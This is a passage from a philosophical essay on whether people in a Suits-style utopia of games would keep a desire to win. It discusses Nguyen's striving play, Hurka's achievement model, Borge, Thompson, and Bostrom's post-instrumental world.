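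This is a good answer to the charge that we can't know what utopian games would be like. It is less clear that anyone would want to play one forever, and a table-tennis rally can get dull after ten minutes. Suits writes of an "endless and endlessly boring summer", and Yorke reasons that machines able to grant any wish could presumably grant immortality. But elsewhere Suits treats life as a timed game that ends with death, so perhaps nobody would have to play forever. It is much easier for a game to hold someone's interest for eighty years than forever, and chess already does that for some people.

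### Whether people could bear to know

Near the end of *The Grasshopper*, Skepticus objects that not everyone is keen on games and that people want some purpose in what they do. This prompts the Grasshopper to imagine the downfall of his utopia. As Kontos recounts it, the citizens decide that if their lives are merely games, those lives are scarcely worth living. They turn carpentry and science back into tasks that people must perform to survive, which ends the automated paradise.

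The vision explains a dream the Grasshopper describes early in the book. In the dream, everyone is playing a game while believing that they are going about their ordinary business. Whenever he convinces someone that they are playing a game, that person ceases to exist. He now takes the dream to mean that most people can't find life worth living unless they believe they are doing something useful.

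This is an awkward way to finish a defence of games as the ideal of existence. People don't reflectively endorse a life that they can enjoy only while they are mistaken about it. According to Research Outreach's account of work by the philosopher Deborah Vossen, Suits leaves his readers to choose between "mass delusion and existential oblivion". Vossen tentatively proposes that the goal of life is being "in the zone", and that people in utopia should devise magnificent games that bring this about. They would probably not worry about whether their lives were useful while they were in the zone, but they might well worry about it afterwards.

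Suits returned to the problem in the sequel. Sailors (2023) explains in *Grasshoppers in the House* that Suits considers a rival utopia for people who love their work and don't do it merely as a means. He argues that they would be playing a game without knowing it, and lists six ways this can happen. For example, people may not realise they have ruled out a more efficient method, or may not know what a game is.

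Suits had already given an example in a 1970 article that Yorke describes. A businessman called Lovegold has been keeping a weaker competitor in business for over a year. On reflection, he realises that he prefers the fun of competing to the extra profit he could make without a rival. When he finds out that he has been playing a game all that time, he says "Live and learn". So at least one of Suits's characters learns the truth about himself without ceasing to exist, though unlike people in utopia, he still has a business to run.

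At the end of the sequel, the ants have run out of work and beg the Grasshoppers for something to do. The Grasshoppers invite them in to play. The ants who take to it live happily, and those who can't adapt stay outside and die. Suits seems by then to have accepted that a life of games wouldn't be right for everyone. But his doubt is about people who have nothing but games. The tennis player, unlike them, has other things to do on Monday and has always known that Saturday's match is only a game.

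## Whether games in utopia would need winners and losers

People in Suits's utopia could spend their lives playing games without anyone losing to anyone else. His definition of a game doesn't require an opponent, so a solitary climber and someone playing patience both qualify. His whole argument is consistent with a utopia of mountaineers, carpenters and crossword solvers where nobody wants to beat anyone else.

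Suits's own examples would fit well in a utopia without winners and losers. Striver and Seeker work alone. The other pastimes that Yorke finds in the text include fixing the kitchen sink, which needs no opponent, and doing philosophy, which can be competitive. Yorke calls these games-by-default, meaning jobs that become games once machines could do them instantly. He thinks Suits must have wanted games-by-design as well, since otherwise no one would need to invent new games. But new games can also be solitary or cooperative.

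The Grasshopper expects victory and defeat to come back along with games, but he doesn't argue that they must. So even if Suits is right about everything else, he has shown only that people would choose to face obstacles, not that they would choose to compete against each other, which the argument from games requires.

### Whether losing would spoil utopia

Keith Thompson argued in *Sport and Utopia* (2004) that utopia has no room for sport because sport has losers. In a world of endless pleasure, he reasoned, everyone should always win, which is impossible in sport. He didn't think casual play would solve the problem, since games without serious competition soon bore adults, and people who love sport want "real sport" in their ideal world. He concluded that the idea of utopia is self-contradictory.

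Borge (2019), in *Suits' Utopia and Human Sports*, replies that a carefree utopia can have losers as long as losing doesn't destroy their happiness. This seems right, because a good life requires only that matches go well on the whole, whereas Thompson wants every match to go well for everybody. With the invented payoffs used earlier, two equally good players who meet every Saturday would each regret about half of their matches but still be glad they played the season.

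Losing probably has to hurt at least a little if players are to keep caring about the result. Thompson could insist that a perfect world has no disappointment, however mild, but that would also exclude climbing, because climbers sometimes fail to reach the top. Contests differ from climbing in that someone is certain to be disappointed, whereas every climber might reach the top.

Other writers would keep the games but change how people play them. In *Grasshopper Theology*, Carlson and Bolt suggest that game-playing might belong to the eschaton, the final state of things in Christian belief, if players thought less about results and more about striving. Yorke offers Suits a more drastic solution, which is to make all utopian games cooperative. People would still struggle against unnecessary obstacles, but without the extreme feelings that come from beating others or losing to them. He also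 wonders whether people raised amid plenty might find competitive games gauche.

### Victories without losers

Borge distinguishes a strong view, that people in utopia would inevitably play games and sports, from a weak view, that they might. He defends the weak view but thinks the strong one is obviously false. He argues that human sports meet needs for competition and domination, which Suits's utopians would not have. If they played at all, they would still try to win, but their reasons for taking up sport would be foreign to us.

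Borge expects that if the utopians were given our psychology back, they would very quickly form a hierarchy and fight for places in it, with or without magnificent new games. This makes it hard to learn from Suits whether the wish to win survives reflection, since neither the utopians with our psychology nor those without it have kept or dropped the wish by thinking about it.

Borge also expects sporting excellence to be absolute in utopia, whereas in our world it is mostly relative, like being tall. He invents a sport called eights, in which players aim to get certain bodily movements right and one player's success takes nothing away from another's.

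Players can perfect a game like this and have nothing left to achieve in it. The novelist Julian Barnes imagined a golfer who looks forward to a round of 18 holes in one and then asks "and then what?" Thompson thought this showed that perfection is boring. Borge agrees that it is for human beings, but says utopians might happily keep playing games that are easy to perfect. They might, but an argument about which desires thoughtful people would keep has to be about people who would share the golfer's worry.

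Borge's other thought experiment adapts the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which could give its users any experiences they liked. Borge imagines a version built to give as much sporting pleasure as possible, and says that its users would experience winning, not losing. Their wins would also have to seem to come from skill. People enjoy the occasional fluke, but Borge thinks a run of random wins would leave them indifferent, just as games of pure chance bore people who haven't bet money on them.

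Borge's evidence is mostly what anyone can see at a sports ground. Competitors at every level try to win, and if they got no joy from it, it would be hard to explain why they arrange competitions instead of just exercising together. The philosopher Robert Simon describes competition as a mutual quest for excellence, but Borge answers that this is an ideal of how sport should be, not a description of how people behave. That is a fair reply to Simon, but plenty of people do just exercise together, so the evidence covers only those who sign up for competitions. It also concerns what they enjoy, which they might not always approve of.

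Every user of the experience machine could win every final without anyone losing, since the beaten opponents would presumably be part of the program. If such victories gave competitors everything they wanted, then they wanted an experience, and utopia could provide it for everybody. If they felt cheated on learning that they had beaten nobody, that would be better evidence of a positional desire, although they might only be upset that they had never really hit the winning shots.

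### What a thinking opponent adds

Playing against opponents can avoid the golfer's problem, and this is probably a better reason to want contests in utopia than any that Suits gave. Hurka holds that a good game is neither impossibly hard nor too easy. Yorke (2018), in *Bernard Suits on capacities*, calls impossibly hard games "punishing" and overly easy ones "trivial". A fixed obstacle can be both at different times. A beginner may find a sliding-block puzzle impossible, become absorbed in it a month later, and find it dull once they know the method.

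A rival who practises as hard as the player does will stay about as difficult to beat. If one of two evenly matched chess players gains 400 Elo points and the other gains none, the first player's expected score rises from 50 to about 91 per cent, and their games become rather dull. If both gain 400 points, the expected score stays at 50 per cent and they play much better chess.

Opponents also adapt during a match, whereas a mountain doesn't get steeper where the climber is weakest. If a tennis player has a poor backhand, a sensible opponent will keep hitting to it, and the player must improve the shot or find a way to protect it. The opponent can then try something else.

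Some skills, such as bluffing at poker or disguising a drop shot, hardly exist without an opponent. Suits thought that people play games to realise capacities that ordinary life gives them little chance to use, and on Yorke's more charitable reading, a utopia of games would try to bring out as many of these capacities as possible. A utopia without contests would then leave out many of them. Yorke would exclude Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, because playing it well requires lying and nobody does wrong in utopia. This seems too strict, because people who play Diplomacy know that the others will lie and have agreed to it.

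Still, a rival is trying to win, not to keep the match pleasantly difficult, and if she improves faster than her opponent, the match will become punishing. Contests stay interesting because people choose opponents of their own standard, join suitable leagues or agree on handicaps. An opponent also can't keep a game interesting once both players have solved it. Two adults who know how to play noughts and crosses will draw every time. Yorke thinks that people with endless time to study chess would solve it too, but that is less obvious. Even if a machine knew the best move in every position, a person couldn't remember them all.

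### Substitutes for a rival

The case for opponents shows that a good game may need a second mind, but not that this mind must belong to somebody who might lose. Crossword setters work hard to mislead solvers, and can keep inventing clues after solvers have learned the old tricks, but they want the solver to succeed in the end. In role-playing games, one participant usually runs the world that the others explore. If the players beat a dragon too easily, that participant can make the next one stronger, and they may all enjoy the game.

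Cooperative board games come close to what Yorke had in mind. The players win or lose together against a shuffled deck of cards, so they can lose without another person beating them. But a human opponent can spot and exploit weaknesses in a way a deck can't, and experienced groups need harder versions. Puzzles have a similar limitation. People can always move on to a new crossword, but it won't change while they are solving it.

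A chess program can play at a beginner's level or far above the world champion's, and its owner can raise the level a little every month. It can respond to each move, and nobody is disappointed when it loses. If chess players wanted only adaptive difficulty from each other, they would by now have little reason to play human beings. Yet according to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, interest in chess has grown since IBM's Deep Blue first beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in 1997. That growth doesn't show that people are playing each other, and some may prefer the machine. But people still enter tournaments against each other, so difficulty can't be the whole attraction.

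The rest of the attraction might be rank, company, or the feeling that the result matters to the opponent. The tennis player's friend would be annoyed to face an opponent who didn't want to win. A machine set to the right level would give the friend an excellent game, but the friend would still have that complaint. A player could want an opponent who cares about winning without wanting to rank above them.

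Removing opponents wouldn't necessarily remove rivalry. Climbers care who reached a summit first, and people who do the same crossword compare their times. Players who only face a machine can compare the levels they have beaten. A utopia of solitary games might therefore have more positional desires than a utopia of tennis, if its people were more inclined to have them.

### Rank once work is unnecessary

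In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) argues that a world without work could be a utopia of sorts, with opportunities for creativity and exploration. His chapter *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) recommends withdrawing into a life of games, along with family and friends, while machines take over tasks such as scientific discovery and the relief of suffering. He adds to Suits's definition the condition that games are trivial, meaning they serve no higher purpose. He thinks people should enjoy them "for the performances they entail, not for the outcomes they realise".

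Danaher's model is the craftsperson, who spends years mastering a skill and loves exercising it. His examples are a chess master, who plans her moves around what her opponent might do, and a furniture-maker and a blacksmith, who have no opponent. The good he hopes to find in games therefore doesn't require a rival. He treats competition mainly as a threat, because craftspeople who have to compete for money or some other reward may become absorbed in the competition instead of the craft.

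This needn't count against the chess master's desire to win. Her moves are skilful partly because they are good ways of beating someone, so she can hardly attend to her craft without trying to win. Danaher worries instead about a player who uses the game to get something outside it. He concedes that people in a world of games would probably still want fame and social status, and might use games to get them. But he argues that removing economic pressure would be an improvement even if the pressure for status remained.

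That assumes competition for status would not increase, but it might. The Economist cites Hirsch's argument that as a society gets richer, positional goods make up a greater share of what people want, so they spend more time competing. It suggests this could continue in an AI utopia. Danaher's games would then have to survive among people who no longer worried about rent but cared much more about how they ranked in games such as chess.

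In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do in a "post-instrumental" condition, where no practical purpose requires human effort. Technology in this world can supply almost anything on demand. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog post about the book, names positional goods as one exception that Bostrom recognises and gives the example of being first in a contest.

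Bostrom's use of games doesn't depend on that exception. *Book Review*, a review of *Deep Utopia* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that he turns to sports and games for people who want drama and the possibility of failure, and that he counts climbing Everest among them. Utopians who asked a machine to teleport them to the summit would be cheating, like a climber today who took a helicopter. He also suggests that AI could design tasks for people, which he calls "artificial purpose". Climbers can fail on Everest in many ways, but the climb doesn't require anyone to fail, and an AI could design tasks that work the same way.

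The Economist reports Bostrom's point that some competition is a failure of coordination, because everyone would have time for better things if they all agreed to stop. The article treats sport, though, as a kind of competition that has intrinsic value and is worth preserving. Two neighbours who are each extending their houses to outdo the other might be relieved to agree to stop, but two friends who play tennis together would not welcome the same suggestion.

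Human nature is also fully malleable in Bostrom's solved world. Suits removed rivalry from his utopians before the story began, but people in Bostrom's world could presumably decide whether to keep the wish to win, which comes closer to testing whether they endorse it on reflection. The neighbours might well choose to stop caring about each other's houses. The tennis player would have a reason to keep the wish to win, because Saturday's match would be worse without it. But someone who keeps the wish because it improves the match may not value winning very much for its own sake.

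## Wanting to win for the sake of the struggle

A tennis player who keeps the wish to win because it makes for a better match is using the wish as a means. C. Thi Nguyen's account of games centers on people like this. They have to care about winning while they play, but they play for the struggle. He thinks this is how two people can spend an afternoon thwarting each other and both go home satisfied.

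### Taking up a goal and putting it down

Suits had already noticed that golfers want the ball in the hole only so that they can play golf. In *Games and the Art of Agency*, Nguyen (2019) describes friends who open a new board game and sort the pieces into green, blue and gold. Nobody cares about the green tokens yet, and if the dog ate the blue ones, the friends could use pennies instead. Then they read in the rules that whoever collects the most green tokens wins, and they work and scheme to get them until the game ends. Afterwards they put the tokens in a plastic bag and lose all interest in them. Nguyen calls a goal like this a disposable end, because the players take it up for the sake of an activity and drop it when the activity is over.

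Anyone who plays a game in Suits's sense treats the tokens this way. Nguyen adds that some people treat winning itself this way. In what he calls striving play, they take on a wish to win for the sake of the struggle. In achievement play, people want the win for its own sake or for what follows from it, such as money or honour. The same person can do both at once, for example by playing poker for the money and for the fun of it. Striving players may also want the struggle for a further reason, such as their health, which a marathon runner can improve without beating anybody.

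Nguyen's main example is playing racquetball with his wife. He asks us to suppose that they are evenly matched and that a professional offers free lessons to him but not to her. Someone who wanted as many wins as possible would accept, but Nguyen could reasonably decline, because he would start beating her every time and neither of them would enjoy it.

The story is believable, but it doesn't quite show that he has no lasting wish to win. People turn down dessert they want, and he may likewise want to win against his wife but want close games more. Someone who thought only hard-won victories were worth having might also refuse the lessons.

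Nguyen's "stupid games" are better evidence. In one of them, everybody puts a paper bag on their head and stumbles about trying to pull off other people's bags. The last person still wearing one wins, and the best part is watching how long they take to realise it. Such games are fun only if people try to win, but most of the fun is in failing, so players must be able to take on a wish to win that they don't otherwise have. The tennis player isn't hoping to fail amusingly, though, so she may not be playing in the same spirit.

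Nguyen (2016), in *Competition as Cooperation*, also imagines that he, Thi, has a twin called Iht. Thi values being highly skilled at badminton, whereas Iht values the experience of improving and struggling against a difficult opponent. A mad scientist offers them a safe monthly drug that erases the past month's gains in skill. Thi refuses, but Iht should eagerly accept, because he could repeat the early stage of learning, when progress is quickest. They would also disagree about a secret training method that guaranteed a lifetime of easy wins. Thi should take it, while Iht might reasonably refuse for fear of never having another desperate match.

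Neither twin needs to care about rank. A third sibling who cared only about rank would happily take the scientist's drug if his rivals had to take twice as much.

### Why agreeing to play is not enough

A basketball player who blocks an opponent's shot keeps the ball out of the hoop. This does the opponent no real harm in itself, because nobody wants the ball to go through the hoop for its own sake, but it also makes the opponent less likely to win. Nguyen argues that the block frustrates something the opponent cares about if they really want to win, but is part of what they came for if they came for the struggle. He concludes that only striving players can turn competition completely into cooperation.

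In the invented payoffs used earlier, each tennis player got 5 from playing, and the result then added or subtracted 3. If both players care only about the struggle, the 3 stops counting when the match ends, and each gets 5 whatever the score. A player with a 10 per cent chance of winning would no longer have to decline because of the odds, though she might still decline because a one-sided match is unlikely to be worth 5.

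Steven Weimer, another philosopher of sport, has a simpler explanation: blocking a shot is all right because both sides agreed to the game. As Nguyen reports his view, competitors who oppose each other within the rules are keeping an agreement, which is a positive good, and the duty to keep it outweighs the promotion of excellence. If baseball players have all agreed to ban violent retaliation, for instance, retaliating is wrong even if it would raise the standard of play.

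Nguyen replies with two examples. In one, an expert martial artist seeks out cocky beginners, gets their consent and humiliates them. In the other, a man who is annoyed with his wife suggests a game of Diplomacy, suspecting that she will hate being lied to. He warns her that she might not like it, knowing she is stubborn enough to agree anyway, and she is miserable all evening. Everybody consented and nobody broke a rule, so on Weimer's view, as Nguyen understands it, both men did something good, which seems wrong. Weimer could say that the men kept their agreements but acted spitefully, though he would then have to accept that consent isn't enough to make a contest good. Nguyen does accept that consent is probably the right test for physical injuries, such as a boxer's broken nose.

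The design of the game also matters. In *Good Violence, Bad Violence*, Nguyen and Zagal (2016) imagine an insult contest that goes on until somebody cries. Two people could freely agree to play it, but being insulted isn't much of a challenge. In what they call the ideal moral competitive game, a player's best moves would also give the opponent the best challenge. Chess between equals probably comes fairly close to this ideal.

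Chess between an expert and a beginner doesn't give the players a good struggle, so they have to suit each other as well as the game. Nguyen observes that elite sport starts with a game and then finds people who are good at it, whereas families and friends start with the people and look for a game. Someone four feet tall who is spending an afternoon with Michael Jordan would do better to suggest darts than basketball. Strangers rely on rankings and matchmaking systems to find suitable opponents. Nguyen and Zagal discuss a strong chess player who dishonestly lowers his ranking to play novices online. This is wrong partly because the novices haven't agreed to play an expert and won't get much of a game.

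Good intentions are less necessary when the game suits the players. Nguyen says that more than once somebody has brought an aggressive guest to his house who ruined the conversation, and that he responded by getting out a board game. The guest gleefully tried to destroy everyone else in the game, and they enjoyed themselves because his hostility now gave them an interesting challenge. If the guest cares only about winning, the game is good for him only if he wins. The others can enjoy it whether or not he wins, so their motivation is what matters. Robert Simon's idea of competition as a mutual quest for excellence requires more of competitors, because on Nguyen's reading they would have to intend to help each other.

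### What a striving player endorses

Nguyen could accept that thoughtful people would choose contests, that players have to want to win, and that this desire is positional while it lasts. But the argument from games also assumes that people who endorse an activity endorse the desires that go with it. A striving player who reflects after the game endorses the struggle, and endorses the desire to win only as a temporary means to it.

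The struggle itself isn't positional. Suppose a match comes down to one point, and the ball clips the net and could drop on either side. Where it lands decides the ranking but doesn't change the rallies already played, so a player who came only for the struggle has already had what she wanted.

The philosopher J. S. Russell objects that striving players measure themselves against other people while they play, which he considers a bad way to judge one's own worth. Nguyen (2021), in *The opacity of play*, answers that they stop when the game is over and then judge it by something else, such as how much fun it was. He compares a world of achievement players with a world of striving players. If achievement means beating others, the achievement players can't all get what they value, because they can't all come first, whereas the striving players can all have a good struggle.

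This also weakens Fredericks's complaint that exclusionary desires leave other people's desires unmet. The loser's desire to win still goes unmet, but a striving player soon stops wanting to win.

On Nguyen's account, some positional desires survive reflection only in the thin sense that a thoughtful person would arrange to have one for a few hours at a time. Readers of detective stories do something similar. They badly want to know who the murderer is, but they don't want a friend to tell them, and by the following week they may have forgotten.

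### Trying hard while caring provisionally

People who play for the struggle would play oddly if they kept that purpose in mind during the game. In untimed chess, someone who wanted only the struggle would have a reason to put off checkmate. Nguyen tells of a friend's ten-year-old son who enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly so much that he kept giving him money so he could bankrupt him again. To be absorbed in a game, players have to forget for a while why they wanted to play it.

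Nguyen describes wanting to win for the sake of the struggle as creating a temporary agent, interested only in winning, inside the ordinary person. The ordinary person stays aware in the background and can stop the game if a fire alarm goes off or a friend in distress texts. He compares playing to relaxing, which people also can't do while reminding themselves that they need to relax.

Riggle (2021), in *Comments on Thi Nguyen's Games*, suspects that Nguyen's account of players as temporarily caring about winning is too elaborate. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt holds that caring about something partly means being committed to continuing to want it, so temporary caring can look incoherent. Riggle suggests that players only imagine that they care, like a bored oboe student who gets through her scales by imagining that they matter to her as much as Bach. Nguyen had already argued against a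 similar idea. He pointed out that someone watching a horror film may shriek at the monster but doesn't run out of the cinema, whereas a player's wish to win determines what she does. He also argued that a player can really win a Mario game even though the princess in it is fictional.

Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, argues that how players feel and act during a game doesn't settle whether their wish to win is genuine, because people who think the wish is a pretence can agree with Nguyen about those things. Camp thinks the wish is genuine. If it were only imaginary, the argument from games would face a more serious problem, because these players would have no positional desire to endorse.

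Hurka (2021), in *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, a review of Nguyen's book *Games: Agency as Art*, raises a more practical doubt. Many golfers play partly to find out whether they can hole a putt under pressure. Hurka thinks most people can't feel much pressure if their interest in winning is only temporary, which is why even amateurs play for money. The professional Lee Trevino's idea of pressure was playing for five dollars with two in his pocket. If Hurka is right, people who want this kind of struggle must care about the result for some reason that outlasts the round. But in his examples that reason is money or a career, so they don't show that anyone needs a lasting wish to rank above the other golfers.

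### How many players are like this

Watching a match won't always reveal who is playing for the struggle. Stephanie Patridge, a philosopher whose comments on the book Nguyen answers, points out that a fully absorbed striving player should behave just like an achievement player, so the difference may appear only off the court. An athlete who quits a sport while still winning, because it has stopped being enjoyable, was probably playing for the struggle. A smaller test for the tennis player would be to imagine learning on Sunday that the two of them miscounted and she lost. She probably cared about winning as such if the news would spoil her week, and not much if she would laugh about it.

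Camp thinks people seldom seal themselves off as completely as Nguyen describes. In her experience, even skilled and engaged players often pay attention to their relationships with the people around the table, and many slip into achievement play despite themselves. William Morgan, another commentator, says he lacks the "killer instinct" at racquetball. He gives opponents the benefit of the doubt on close serves and avoids exploiting their weaknesses too much. Adrian Currie imagines a rich friend offering a collection of Fabergé eggs to the winner of the game with paper bags. Presumably the players would become much more serious and the game would stop being fun.

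Nguyen replies that he never claimed complete absorption was common, only that it sometimes happens. He expects to find it mostly among serious competitors, such as tournament chess players. Other players may "flicker", looking up from the game now and then to check how everyone is doing. A flickering player might notice a beginner's disastrous opening move, decide not to punish it, and go back to playing hard. In *Defending Games*, Nguyen also tells another critic, Quill Kukla, that not all players are striving players. Riggle has trouble imagining a pure case, since he thinks everyone likes to win.

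Nguyen's account only partly weakens the argument from games. If some people love contests without any lasting wish to outrank anyone, then loving contests doesn't prove that a person has such a wish. But many players probably do have it, along with a love of the struggle, and the account doesn't show that they would lose it if they thought about it more.

### Whether a borrowed desire counts

The philosopher Elijah Millgram argued that people can't acquire a real desire just because it would be useful to have. He imagined a car salesman who takes a pill that makes him want moonroofs, so that he can sell them with more enthusiasm. The salesman then loses his job and is offered, as a parting gift, a discount on all the extras if he buys a car. Millgram thinks he won't pay for a moonroof, because he will remember why he seemed to want one. If the same were true of games, striving play would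 be impossible.

Nguyen answers that the salesman benefits from merely having the desire, whereas a player benefits from acting on it. A player who longed to win but made no effort would get no struggle. Striving players therefore have good reason to act on their desire to win, and Nguyen concludes that the desire is real while it lasts.

This seems right, but a real desire can still fail to survive reflection. By Monday, a striving player no longer wants to have won Saturday's game, though she still approves of having wanted to win it. She would want to win again next Saturday, and learning more about games needn't change that. In *Games Unlike Life* (2023), a reply to Camp and Millgram, Nguyen says that players do deliberate about their ends when they reflect on which games to play. So a person can choose the wish to win carefully, even if she forgets her reasons once she starts playing.

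Wanting to win for the sake of the struggle also differs from most desires for rank as a means to something else. Any of Tyssedal's ten job-seekers could lose interest in rank if they heard of another way to get a job. If Nguyen is right, a tennis player can't do the same, because she has to try to win to get the absorbed struggle she enjoys. She could get absorbed in a crossword or a cooperative board game without wanting to beat anyone, but she would have to give up tennis.

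A disposable end is sometimes hard to give up. Nguyen admits that playing the computer game *Civilization IV* nearly ended his career. He would quit, curse himself for the wasted hours, swear to delete the game, and immediately start another round. He regards this as weakness of will. It is a good example of a wish to win that persists even though the player rejects it on reflection, much like the smoker's craving for cigarettes.

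### Hurka's doubts about the value of the struggle

Even if people can play for the sake of the struggle, the struggle may not be valuable enough to explain why they devote years to a game. Nguyen emphasizes aesthetic experiences of one's own actions. A chess player may enjoy the elegance of a move that escapes a trap, and a climber may enjoy feeling that a route demands everything she has. Hurka accepts such experiences are worth having, but thinks most of the value of skilled play comes from doing something difficult.

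Hurka points out that a runner who forces herself on through exhaustion is doing something difficult without any obvious beauty. Players also can't always attend to what they are experiencing. When the basketball player Kawhi Leonard was about to take a last-second shot to win a playoff series, he had to think about the rim and the defender's hand, not about the harmony between his abilities and the task. Hurka also objects that an easy climb can stretch a novice as far as a hard one stretches an expert. If being stretched were what mattered, the novice would have no reason to improve.

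Nguyen accepts that a novice may be having the more valuable experience, even if spectators would rather watch the expert. He also argues that difficulty can't explain why players value equally hard games so differently. Bouldering guidebooks grade climbs for difficulty from V0 to V16 and usually also give each one up to four stars for quality. Many climbers on a trip look for stars instead of the hardest climbs they can manage. A critic whom Nguyen admires gave 9.5 out of 10 to one railway board game and 3.5 to another that was about as difficult. Hurka can accept that players want more than difficulty, since he says that aesthetic experience may give people an additional reason to play.

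Hurka's last argument seems stronger. He imagines someone on Nozick's experience machine having all the experiences of climbing a difficult rock face while sitting still. If those experiences were most of what made climbing valuable, the machine would be nearly as good as a real climb. Hurka thinks it would be far worse, because the person on the machine hasn't met any challenge. Nguyen doesn't address this argument in his reply. He could say that striving players want to be really engaged in the struggle, as his 2016 definition of striving play allows, but then he would have to put less weight on experience.

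If Hurka is right, even someone who plays for the challenge may still care days later about what she achieved in a match. Beating a good opponent is often the difficult part of a contest, so her wish to win might not fade when the match ends. But she could value doing something difficult without wanting to rank above her opponent, since coming close to winning a long match may be almost as difficult as winning it.

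## Wanting excellence, wanting victory and wanting to be the best

Many tennis players still care days after a match whether they won. They want more from the match than the struggle, so Nguyen's idea of striving play can't fully explain their motives. But they may not want to outrank anyone. A player might care about the win because it shows that she played well, or simply because she wants to have won that match. She might also want to be the best player in the club, which looks much more like a desire for rank.

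### Competition as a quest for excellence

Robert Simon thought that competitors at their best seek excellence. Torres and Hager (2007) quote his description of competitive sport as "a mutually acceptable quest for excellence through challenge" in *De-emphasizing Competition in Organized Youth Sport*. Each side gives the other the hardest test it can, and both may meet that test well although only one can win. Winning then matters mainly as evidence that a competitor has met the opponent's challenge. Simon calls it an important criterion for this, and sometimes the only one.

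A result can be misleading evidence of how well a team played. A football team can play beautifully, hit the post four times and lose to a deflected shot. Most footballers would mind this a good deal, but if they wanted only excellence, they would have little reason to, much as a student who understands calculus has little reason to mind a marking error that affects nothing else.

Simon's supporters don't always distinguish excellence from rank. Torres and Hager say that, on a view like his, winners and losers can both display excellence, but the most important goal of a contest is to find out which side is superior. Since only one side can be superior to the other, that goal concerns rank as well as excellence.

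The difference matters in the case Torres and Hager discuss, a set of American guidelines that tell youth leagues not to keep score for children under nine. They object that scores, though imperfect, show how the players' skills compare, and that without them the children aren't really competing. They seem right about competing. But even without a score, a seven-year-old who wants to learn to pass a football can see whether her pass reached anybody, though she can't see as easily whether her team did better than the other one.

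Nguyen objects that Simon has described training. Players on a mutual quest for excellence would take turns setting each other problems just hard enough to be useful, which is what teammates do in practice. In a game, a basketball player with an easy two-point shot takes it. Nguyen argues that if she were there to develop and display her athletic ability, she should try a difficult lay-up instead, because she would show more skill by making it and learn more by missing it. Simon could answer that taking the easy shot is itself a competitive excellence, but Nguyen would still object that hardly anyone is trying to help an opponent during a game.

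This shows that players don't aim at excellence from moment to moment, but excellence may still be why they play. Someone can take a driving test to find out how well she drives, and spend the whole test trying to pass. Nguyen's own striving players forget during the game why they wanted to play, and Simon's players could do the same. Simon's players would also have a good reason to play matches and not only train, because some skills show only when an opponent is really trying to stop the player.

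### How much more the winner achieves

If players want excellence, it would help to know what is good about it and whether the winner has more of it. Hurka again points to difficulty. Tying a shoelace is not normally an achievement, and building a successful business is a greater achievement than making one sale. In his half of a paper with Tasioulas, he gives a simple model of how such achievements add up, which he admits is artificial.

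The model has seven goals in a pyramid. Four are at the bottom, and reaching them in pairs is the means to two in the middle, which are in turn the means to one at the top. Every goal that a person reaches, other than by luck, is worth 1 unit, plus 1 more for each other goal reached as a means to it. For someone who reaches them all, the sums are:

- Bottom goals: 4 × 1 = 4
- Middle goals: 2 × (1 + 2) = 6
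- Top goal: 1 + 6 = 7

A person who reaches all seven goals in the hierarchy scores 17, while someone who reaches seven unrelated goals scores only 7. Hurka says that if a person reaches the lower six but misses the top one, the missed goal drops out of the hierarchy and gains nothing from the goals beneath it, which leaves 10. He applies this to the baseball player Pete Rose and concludes that if Rose's opponents played as well as he did but his team won the World Series, Rose's play was intrinsically better than theirs.

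The winner gets the extra 7 for reaching her top goal through a series of lesser ones, not for outranking the loser. Suppose a golfer's middle goals are a good front nine and a good back nine, and her bottom goals are to drive straight and putt well on each. She reaches all six and goes round in 79. If her top goal was to break 80, her round is worth 17. If her top goal was to beat her friend, her round is worth 17 if the friend took 81 and 10 if the friend took 78. The friend's score matters only because she made it part of her goal. With either top goal, the 7 consists of 1 for reaching it and 6 for the goals that led to it. A runner who set out to finish exactly fourth, and did so through an equally elaborate plan, would also get the 7.

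Hurka's model gives people a reason to prefer goals that everyone can reach. Two golfers who both break 80 have a total of 34 units. If each wants to beat the other instead, and they do equally well at everything else, their total is 27.

An opponent can make up for this by making the task more complicated. Extending the pyramid to fifteen goals in four layers gives 49 units for complete success and 34 if only the top goal is missed. Losing a match that required the larger plan would then be worth twice as much as winning one that required the smaller. A player who cared about achievement in this sense would want strong opponents, but she would want to beat them only because that was the goal she had set herself.

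Difficulty may depend on other people. In *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, Dunkle argues that an achievement is difficult to the extent that others would have to work hard to compete with it, however hard the person who did it worked. If so, achievement is a positional good, because the golfer's 79 becomes a smaller achievement when everybody else improves. Wanting to achieve something would then be a positional desire, but only mildly, because a whole running club can finish a marathon that most people would need months of training to attempt, without any member having to beat another.

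This is a good but inconclusive reason to doubt that excellence is independent of rank. On Hurka's model, a round of 79 in golf involves just as many connected goals after everyone at the club has learned to shoot 79. Other people's abilities needn't matter on Sukaina Hirji's account either. She thinks effort is too narrow a basis for achievement, and that an achievement is an activity that fully exercises any of a range of valuable human capacities.

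### Whether hard things are worth doing

John Tasioulas, who wrote the other half of Hurka's paper, doubts that difficulty alone makes anything good. In *Games and the Good Life*, Ridge (2021) describes Tasioulas's example of Joe, who spends his life counting the blades of grass in lawns. Joe counts by hand for twelve hours a day, fasts every other day, and can recall the total for each lawn at the end of the year. He gets through ten times as many lawns as an amateur would. Joe has achieved a difficult goal, but Tasioulas sees almost nothing valuable in what he does.

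Tasioulas thinks that success at an activity is worth having only if something else makes the activity worthwhile. In games this is usually play. Joe's counting looks less pointless if he does it for fun, for no more than a week a year, and other people join in. It looks better still if they compete and hold an annual festival. But the competition seems to help by making the counting more playful and sociable, and the person who came ninth could enjoy the festival as much as the winner.

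Many games also have little to do with achievement. Tasioulas mentions a pensioner's weekly bingo and factory workers kicking a ball about in their lunch break, and complains that Hurka defends games in the spirit of the work ethic. The complaint is a bit unfair, since Hurka set out to explain only the value of good games that are reasonably hard. But the examples are a useful reminder that a person can enjoy a contest without being very good at it or wanting to be.

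Ridge takes a position between the two. He agrees with Tasioulas that difficulty needs to be combined with some other value, but thinks that value could be beauty or physical fitness as well as play. A chess player who wins with an elegant combination has done something both difficult and beautiful, which makes her enjoyment of the game more valuable. So an achievement sometimes helps to explain why the play was so good, as well as sometimes being worth having because of the play.

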